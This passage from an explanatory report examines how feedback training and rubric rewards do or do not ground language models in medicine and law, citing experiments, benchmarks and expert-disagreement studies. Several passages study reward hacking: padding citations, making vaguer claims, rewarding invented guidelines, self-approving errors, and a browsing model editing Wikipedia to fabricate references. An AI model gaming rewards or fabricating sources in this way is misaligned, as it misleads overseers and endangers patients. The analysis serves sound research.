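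About one in eight of the claims that the checker flagged were in fact supported, so training also penalizes some reasonable inferences. In a separate check, physicians accepted 82% of claims that needed one step of medical reasoning beyond the source, while GPT-5.5 accepted only 68%. An assistant trained to satisfy a strict judge may learn to repeat its documents without reasoning from them, so the nurse using it would have to draw the conclusions.

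Chen and colleagues looked for specific ways the model could exploit the reward. It could cite many search results for each claim to raise the chance that one supported it, so the reward includes a small penalty for extra searches. It could also make its claims vaguer, since vague claims are easier to support. This did not appear to happen at the chosen settings, where the fully trained model's sentences mentioned slightly more medical terms than those of the model trained only on answers. Doubling the weight on support raised the evidence score from 82.6 to 86.2, but the model began to hedge and lost about a point of accuracy.

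The most reassuring evidence comes from judges that played no part in training. Physicians examined 300 cited claims and found that 29.9% of those from the answer-only model and 5.2% of those from the full model lacked support, close to GPT-5.5's figures. The sample included extra claims that GPT-5.5 had rejected, so these percentages are better evidence of the gap between the models than of the exact rates.

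RLFH has less protection because the model being trained labels its own statements. Its developers warn that such a model might make errors and then approve them. Their tests have shown no sign of this so far. With Qwen2.5-72B doing the final scoring, the model did slightly better when it judged its own statements during training than when a frozen copy of it judged them.

Checking claims one at a time misses some failures. If the leaflet says to start at 25 mg but to halve the dose in kidney disease, the reply "Start at 25 mg" contains one fully supported claim but could still harm a patient. Catching the omission requires a list of what the reply should contain, like the one the physicians wrote for the evidence score. As another remedy for selective evidence, Nakano and colleagues suggested training models to find evidence both for and against a claim.

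### When the source is wrong

An assistant that keeps to its documents will repeat the dose from an outdated leaflet and support it with a genuine quotation, even if the checker is perfect. Tamo and colleagues acknowledge that their reward doesn't test whether the evidence is correct, and that well-cited reasoning can look authoritative when the conclusion is wrong.

Training for faithfulness makes the quality of the documents matter more. When the search results were irrelevant, MedAgent-R1's full model answered 58.5% of questions correctly, compared with 69.4% for the model trained only on answers. The full model's lower accuracy shows that it relies on its evidence. Developers want a model that uses good passages but answers from memory or abstains when the passages are useless. The reward in this experiment didn't train for that, because it scored claims only against whatever the search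 returned.

A hospital's own leaflets are easier to control than sources on the open web. The hospital can remove old leaflets, show the date of each one beside the quotation and have a pharmacist review changes. Nakano and colleagues point out that a web-browsing model able to fill in forms could even edit Wikipedia to create a reliable-looking reference, and that reinforcement learning would probably reinforce this behaviour if the model stumbled on it. They limited WebGPT to searching and following existing links, so it could not make such edits.

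## How well does it ground a model in specialised fields such as medicine and law?

Feedback training can make a model answer much more like a doctor or a lawyer, but a reward can't supply facts that the base model never learned. The training adds little professional knowledge unless it also includes that knowledge, for example in another model's answers. Laypeople can't judge expert answers, and experts are expensive and often disagree. A reward model trained on general conversation may also score answers inaccurately in fields its training data didn't cover.

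### Answers that only an expert can check

A labeler who can't check a dose can still judge a reply's clarity and tone, but these may not match its accuracy. In *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026), ten laypeople and five physicians rated the same AI answers to patients' questions. Laypeople tended to find ChatGPT's answers harder to understand when physicians considered them more accurate and complete. They tended to trust Gemini's answers more when physicians considered them more accurate. A lay preference for readable answers could therefore have pushed ChatGPT away from accuracy, although the groups were too small to show how common this is.

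People may also be too trusting of AI medical advice. *The trust in AI-generated health advice (TAIGHA) scale and short version (TAIGHA-S)* cites an MIT study in which patients often trusted medical recommendations from AI more than those from clinicians, even when the AI was demonstrably wrong, and were less inclined to question the AI's recommendations. Labelers who share this bias would pass it on to the reward model. In Wen and colleagues' experiment, evaluators accepted more wrong answers after RLHF even though they had the source or could run the code.

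### Experts who disagree

Hiring doctors to judge medical answers solves that problem, but doctors often disagree. HealthBench, a medical test that OpenAI published in 2025, includes a large set of doctors' judgments on whether an AI answer met a particular criterion, such as one about emergency referrals.

*Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 of these judgments from 186 physicians. Two physicians usually graded each case, and the graders disagreed in 22.5% of cases. They marked criteria as met 77% of the time. Two physicians marking at random at that rate would disagree in about 35% of cases, so agreement was better than chance but far from complete.

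Differences between physicians, such as how strict they were, explained only 2.4% of the variation in their verdicts. Differences between criteria explained 15.8%, and the remaining 81.8% depended on the particular case. Missing context or an ambiguous question more than doubled the odds of disagreement, while real medical uncertainty had no effect. A developer could therefore reduce disagreement slightly by giving graders details such as the patient's age and kidney function, but missing context explained only about 3% of the variation.

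Agreement was much worse in mental health. Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, asked three psychiatrists to rate 360 AI answers on eight factors, using shared instructions. Reliability, the share of variation in the ratings that reflects real differences between the answers, ranged from 0.087 to 0.295, below a common minimum of 0.40. Agreement was worst on suicide and self-harm, where a bad answer does the most damage, and best on ADHD.

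Averaging more ratings helps if the disagreement is random. If those figures are treated as the reliability of one psychiatrist, a standard formula shows that reaching a reliability of 0.8 would take 10 psychiatrists per answer at the top of the range and 42 at the bottom, which few developers could afford.

Jafari and colleagues found that the disagreement wasn't random, so even 42 psychiatrists might not help. In interviews, one of the three put safety first, another put keeping the person engaged first, and the third stressed cultural background. Suppose the first gives 5 out of 5 to a reply that only urges a suicidal user to call a crisis line, and the second gives it 1. They reverse those ratings for a reply that keeps the conversation going, and both give a vague reply 3. All three replies average 3, so a reward model trained on the averages learns that the vague reply is as good as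 the others. Pooling conflicting preferences causes the same problem with ordinary labelers.

### Judges from outside the field

A developer who can't afford experts may rely on a general reward model or an AI judge. Pan, Liang and Lin (2026) note in *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* that even within one field, a reward model has to extrapolate as training changes the policy, and small changes in wording can shift its scores substantially. A new field also brings unfamiliar terms and rules.

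Most of the evidence on specialised fields concerns AI judges. *The Generative Reasonable Person* (2025) compared the judgments of AI models, laypeople and legal professionals from elite law schools on the same questions. Most models were closer to the laypeople. *Explainable AI in Usable Privacy and Security* (2025) cites a similar pattern across expert fields, with lay users often agreeing with AI judges and experts disagreeing more. Telling the judge to act as an expert only partly closes the gap.

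If these results hold for the judges developers use in training, replacing lay labelers with a general AI judge would make feedback cheaper but not much more expert. Tamo and colleagues suspected a related weakness in their second medical checker, which had no biomedical training. A more direct test would compare one reward model's choices with those of specialists, in fields it had trained on and fields it hadn't.

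### Facts the base model never learned

Reinforcement learning from human feedback rewards only answers that the model writes, so even a perfect judge can't teach it the dose of a new drug if that dose was missing from the base model's training data.

Chen, Xie and colleagues (2026) tested this in *HuatuoGPT-3* with a fictional drug called AHA-Medicine. They asked the model for the most powerful medicine of 2026. The teacher outputs, a set of answers prepared in advance, named the drug but didn't reveal that it was invented. The model earned 0.5 for naming the drug and 1.0 for recognising that it was fictitious.

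Reinforcement learning without the teacher outputs failed because the model never came across the name. Adding a teacher output to each GRPO group barely helped. The version of GRPO tested scales each token's update by the token's current probability, so a token with a probability of 0.001 gets about a thousandth of the update that supervised fine-tuning would give it. The name was new to the model, so its tokens were among the least probable and were barely updated.

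Supervised fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning taught the model the name, but the model stopped at the 0.5 reward. It had learned to repeat the claim without questioning it. The experiment used a single invented fact, so it illustrates the mechanism but doesn't measure how often the mechanism matters.

Fine-tuning on new facts can also make a model hallucinate more. Gekhman and colleagues reported in 2024 that a model learned unfamiliar facts more slowly than familiar ones, and that it hallucinated more as it learned them. A likely reason is that the training rewards the model for stating specifics that its earlier knowledge doesn't support. If the example answers contain fifty doses the model never saw, it learns those doses and also learns to state a dose when it has no basis for one.

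It seems safer to add knowledge during pretraining. Li, Chen and colleagues (2024) found in *The Dawn After the Dark* that adding specialised text, such as scientific papers, to the pretraining data greatly reduced hallucinations in that field, while adding more text in general had little effect. The models also hallucinated more about facts that were rarer in the pretraining data.

### One method in five fields

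*The Dawn After the Dark* also makes an early comparison of feedback training across fields, using two 7-billion-parameter models, Alpaca and Vicuna. GPT-4 listed the false statements in each model's answers and rewrote the answers until it found none, for up to five rounds. The researchers trained a reward model to prefer the rewritten answers, then used it to train Alpaca and Vicuna with PPO. They call this RLHF, although GPT-4 supplied the preferences.

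They tested the models on 1,000 questions, about 200 per field. GPT-4 also graded the answers, and its verdicts matched those of human labelers more than 91% of the time in every field. The table shows the percentage of answers that contained at least one false statement. The last column gives the result for the original Vicuna when it could read two snippets from a web search.

| Field | Alpaca | Alpaca after RLHF | Vicuna | Vicuna after RLHF | Vicuna with search |
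|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biomedicine | 75.6 | 67.0 | 72.6 | 70.9 | 43.2 |
| Finance | 73.4 | 70.1 | 73.1 | 70.3 | 61.4 |
| Science | 48.0 | 47.0 | 49.5 | 48.5 | 34.8 |
| Education | 78.8 | 64.0 | 70.8 | 68.3 | 60.3 |
| Open-domain questions | 65.3 | 55.3 | 64.5 | 53.8 | 51.2 |

RLHF clearly helped both Alpaca and Vicuna on open-domain questions, which need only general knowledge. In biomedicine it clearly helped Alpaca but improved Vicuna by less than two points. The gains in science were about one point, too small to distinguish from chance with 200 questions. Part of the improvement elsewhere came from shorter answers, which leave less room for errors.

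Li and colleagues recommend feedback training in more specialised fields. The mix of prompts may matter, since about 2,800 training questions were open-domain and each of the other fields supplied between 900 and 1,500. But two snippets from a search engine helped Vicuna more than RLHF did in all five fields, and the difference in biomedicine was nearly 28 points. We would expect this if the models mainly lacked facts. Both models are outdated, so the sizes of these effects are a poor guide to current systems.

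### Rubrics written by experts

Experts can contribute more per hour by writing rubrics than by choosing between answers, and a rubric also records why an answer is good. Suppose a pharmacist writes this one for a question about a drug:

| Criterion | Points |
|---|---|
| States the right dose | +5 |
| Names an important interaction | +3 |
| Cites a guideline that doesn't exist | −4 |

An answer can earn at most 8 points. One that gives the right dose (5 points) and cites an invented guideline (−4 points) earns 1 point, a score of 0.125. With the right dose alone, it would score 0.625.

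The points also determine how accurate the judge has to be. Suppose a model can add a paragraph that names the interaction and supports it with an invented guideline. If the judge always spots the invention, the paragraph gains 3 points and loses 4, for a net loss of 1. But if the judge spots invented guidelines only 70% of the time, the average penalty is 2.8 points and the paragraph gains 0.2 on average. With these weights, the judge has to catch at least three invented guidelines in four, or training will encourage them.

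The rubric also needs to penalise a wrong dose, as in the abstention experiments, because a wrong dose and "I cannot tell" both currently score 0.

HealthBench uses this kind of scoring on a large scale. According to *ClinConsensus* (2026), 262 physicians wrote 48,562 criteria for 5,000 conversations, with a median of 11 per example, and GPT-4.1 does the grading. Borgohain and Mariathas report that GPT-4.1 agreed with physicians about as well as physicians agreed with each other (55% to 75%). Since the physicians' judgments are the standard, a more accurate grader would be hard to recognise.

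A newer test, HealthBench Professional, uses requests from clinicians. According to *MDIA* (2026), the test's creators narrowed 15,079 conversations down to 525. For each conversation, the points a model earned are divided by the positive points available, and its overall score is the average across all 525. Answers written by physicians scored 43.7, and Chen and colleagues report 62.5 for GPT-6 Astra.

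That doesn't show that GPT-6 Astra is a better doctor, because a rubric gives points for what an answer mentions, and a physician may leave out things that a colleague would take for granted. The test does adjust scores for length, which reduces the advantage of mentioning more. *MDIA* also points out that the company behind the test sells models, and that such scores can't replace trials with clinicians.

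### Where the scores are weak

An average over all of medicine can hide large differences between specialties. *InclusionMed* (2026) evaluated 22 models and broke down the HealthBench Professional results of the ten that ranked highest overall. The median score was 60.6 in obstetrics and gynaecology, but 49.9 in paediatrics and 49.4 in psychiatry, where Jafari and colleagues' experts disagreed so much.

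The models were best at communicating with patients, with a median score of 69.1. They were worst at medical calculation, which a nurse needs to work out a child's dose, with a median of 47.0. Scores on safety and ethics varied most, from 21.0 for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash to 62.5 for GPT-6 Astra.

The original HealthBench has become less useful for comparing models. The InclusionMed team ran it on eight models and left it out of their index because it didn't separate the models well enough. Three tests of medical knowledge failed because the models scored close to the maximum.

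### Making a hundred expert judgments go further

In *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains*, Bansal, Amer and colleagues (2026) looked for a way to train a model with very little expert time. They work at the investment company Vanguard, where judging an answer may require knowledge of regulations and the company's own terms. Their model rewrites a user's question so that a search engine finds better documents.

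1. Experts grade about 100 rewritten questions from 0 to 2 and explain each grade.
2. The researchers turn the explanations into a rubric with four weighted criteria. Keeping the user's meaning counts for 35%, naming the key people, dates or figures for 25%, being specific for 25% and being well formed for 15%.
3. They check that a judge model using the rubric ranks rewrites as the experts did.
4. GRPO trains the rewriter on a mix of the rubric score and an automatic score for whether the search found the answer.

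Combining the automatic score with the rubric gives GRPO more to learn from, because the model learns nothing from a group whose rewards are all the same. When the reward was 1 if the search found the answer and 0 otherwise, only 6.5% of groups had any difference in reward. With the combined reward, about 44% did.

The best version found the answer among the top three documents 74.0% of the time. That was six points more than the version trained with the right-or-wrong reward (68.0%), but only about two points more than searching with the user's original question (71.9%). The rubric added about two points, since the version trained with the detailed automatic score alone also reached 71.9%.

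The experiment also didn't test finance. Its questions came from the general-purpose Natural Questions set, and none of the four criteria is specific to finance. The experiment shows that a small amount of expert judgment can guide a lot of training, but not that this judgment teaches the model a field's knowledge. A hundred examples are also unlikely to include a rule that matters once a year.

### Adapting a model to medicine by reinforcement learning

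Chen and colleagues trained base models for medicine without a separate stage of supervised fine-tuning. Their method, OnePO, is a form of GRPO with occasional help from a teacher model, and is the one that passed the AHA-Medicine test.

1. For each question, the model writes eight answers. A stronger model, such as DeepSeek-V3.2, has already written one.
2. A checker scores answers to multiple-choice questions. A judge model scores answers to open questions against a rubric.
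3. If the teacher's answer scores higher than all eight, it replaces one of them at random. Otherwise it plays no part in that update.
4. When the teacher's answer contains tokens to which the model gives a probability below 0.1, the method scales up their effect, so that they count about as much as in supervised fine-tuning.

As the model improves, its own answers match or beat the teacher's more often, and by the end of training nearly all the teacher's answers are no longer used. When the researchers kept using them throughout training, the model scored 52.7 on HealthBench instead of 65.4, close to the teacher's 51.9.

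The first four rows of the table show Qwen3-8B trained on 20,000 questions, with DeepSeek-V3.2 as the teacher. Medbullets and MedXpertQA are multiple-choice tests of medical knowledge and reasoning.

| | HealthBench | HealthBench Professional | Medbullets | MedXpertQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B base model | 22.1 | 0.0 | 30.7 | 11.7 |
| Reinforcement learning, no teacher | 59.8 | 32.0 | 48.1 | 20.0 |
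| Supervised fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning | 64.5 | 35.8 | 63.5 | 22.5 |
| OnePO | 67.2 | 37.1 | 65.2 | 25.9 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 55.5 | 33.3 | 80.5 | 40.8 |
| HuatuoGPT-3-27B (Qwen3.8-27B after OnePO) | 70.1 | 71.4 | 87.3 | 48.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 57.8 | 62.5 | 88.9 | 64.4 |

The 8-billion-parameter model in the second row, trained without a teacher, learned enough about what the rubrics reward to beat GPT-6 Astra on HealthBench, but it answered 20% of MedXpertQA correctly, compared with GPT-6 Astra's 64%. A high rubric score is therefore weak evidence of medical knowledge. The teacher's answers added 17 points on Medbullets, which suggests they supplied knowledge or reasoning that the model couldn't find by sampling its own answers.

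HuatuoGPT-3-27B shows the same imbalance. Training more than doubled its score on HealthBench Professional but added only 7 points on MedXpertQA, where it still trails GPT-6 Astra by 16 points. It was trained from Qwen3.8-27B, so its results show what medical reinforcement learning adds to an already capable model. The evidence on raw base models comes from the smaller experiments.

The training closely resembled the test. Its rubrics were in HealthBench's format, and the judge had learned from GPT-4.1, which also grades HealthBench. A different model grades HealthBench Professional, and the gains there were large too, so the trained model didn't merely learn one grader's quirks. But physicians didn't write the training rubrics. GPT-5 Chat produced the researchers' own set from published case reports, so its medical mistakes could have become part of the reward. Chen and colleagues describe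 the model as a research prototype not intended for clinical use.

They also tried the method on law, with a 4-billion-parameter base model and a reward for matching the correct answer. The score on the LexEval legal test rose from 18.6 to 46.5 without a teacher and to 51.9 with OnePO. Supervised fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning reached 50.7, so OnePO's advantage was small.

### Training from a written policy

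Professions write down many of their rules, so it may be possible to train a model directly from those documents. PolicyAlign, from Wu and colleagues, trains a model to behave as if a safety policy were in its prompt, without using labelers. A strong model reads the policy and writes requests that would break it. For each request, the method compares the probability that the model being trained assigns to its own answer with the probability it assigns to the answer it would give if the policy were in its prompt. It keeps the requests with the largest difference, because the policy changes the model's behaviour most on those.

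The researchers applied this to Qwen2.5-7B in law, finance and medicine. GPT-4o scored how harmful the model's answers to unsafe requests were, from 1 to 5. On one test in each field, the average fell from 3.94 to 2.08 in law, from 4.29 to 2.21 in finance and from 1.75 to 1.10 in medicine. The fields used different tests, so the starting scores aren't comparable. The model still answered 98.5% of harmless legal requests and 99.3% of harmless financial ones.

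PolicyAlign didn't improve the model's knowledge. Accuracy on FinanceBench, a set of financial questions, stayed at 42%, and accuracy on a medical exam slipped from 58.9% to 57.3%. Supervised fine-tuning on example answers lowered the medical score more, to 46.0%. PolicyAlign can teach a model which legal requests to refuse, but a hospital or law firm would still need another way to make the model's answers correct.

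Each test was also a single request with no follow-up, and the method assumes that the policy is clear. Wu and colleagues leave open what to do when a policy has several versions or conflicts with another, both of which are common in law.

### A legal case: rules that change and differ by place

*LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025) tested AI models on the membership exam for Poland's National Appeal Board, which decides disputes over public contracts. On average, the models scored 72% on factual questions but less than 40% on legal reasoning. Their written decisions named the wrong judicial panels and cited provisions that don't exist, including Article 514(4) of the procurement law. When another AI model graded the exam, its marks differed substantially from the human examiners'.

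Feedback from general labelers would help little here, because few of them know Polish procurement law and an invented article number looks like a real one. An AI judge whose marks differ from the examiners' would also be a poor source of reward.

Feedback can also make a model less likely to follow a new rule, even if the labelers were right when they gave it. In an invented example, the deadline for an appeal was 10 days when labelers compared answers, and parliament later changed it to 15. The base model wrote "10 days" 95% of the time, and 90 labelers in 100 correctly preferred that answer. At β = 1, the ideal policy writes "15 days" only 0.6% of the time, down from 5%. Suppose a lawyer then puts the new statute in the prompt, which multiplies the odds of "15 days" by 100. The base model would give the right deadline 84% of the time, but the trained model only 37%.

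Rules that differ by place cause a similar problem. *InclusionMed* could identify the country for 338 of its 1,034 medical tasks, and 318 of those were set in the United States. *ClinConsensus* notes that HealthBench doesn't cover guidelines specific to China, and provides 2,500 cases based on Chinese practice. A model trained on mostly American criteria could lose points for an answer that is correct in China.

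### A medical case: the danger nobody thought of

The TAIGHA study mentions a ChatGPT user who was hospitalized with bromism, or bromide poisoning, after following advice on how to eat less salt. A labeler comparing two replies about salt would probably check whether they were clear and sensible, but hardly any would think to check for bromide. A physician writing a rubric for the question might not either. If no comparison or criterion covers a danger, the reward can't steer the model away from it.

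The problem is likely to be worst in fields with less research. In interviews reported in *Dr. GPT Will See You Now, but Should It?* (2025), one physician praised AI answers about coughs and colds. Another expected better answers in well-researched fields than in rheumatology, allergy and immunology, or dermatology.

### Does retrieval do better?

Retrieval suits rules that change, because replacing a document is much easier than retraining a model. The five-field comparison supports retrieval more generally, since search reduced false answers more than RLHF did in every field. But hallucinations increased when Li and colleagues gave models less relevant documents. In finance, ChatGPT with search gave fewer answers containing an error, but the average share of false statements per answer rose from 13.6% to 15.3%.

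When rules differ by country, the search also has to find the right country's document, so the hospital should limit the search to its own guidelines. Finding the right statute may still not be enough, because the models tested on the Polish exam were much better at recalling rules than at applying them.

Retrieval helps least with rare cases. It can't find a warning that nobody has written, and it may miss one that exists. For example, a warning about bromide helps only if the search returns it for a question about salt.

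The evidence from specialised medical tools is also inconclusive. EMARKETER's *GPT, Gemini, and Claude surpass medical AI tools in physician tests* reports that researchers at NYU Langone, a hospital system in New York, compared two tools built for clinicians, OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI, with GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. The general models did better, but the tests may have favoured them, because their training data include medical exams and one of the tests was OpenAI's HealthBench. A fairer test of retrieval would use guidelines that changed after the general models' training ended.
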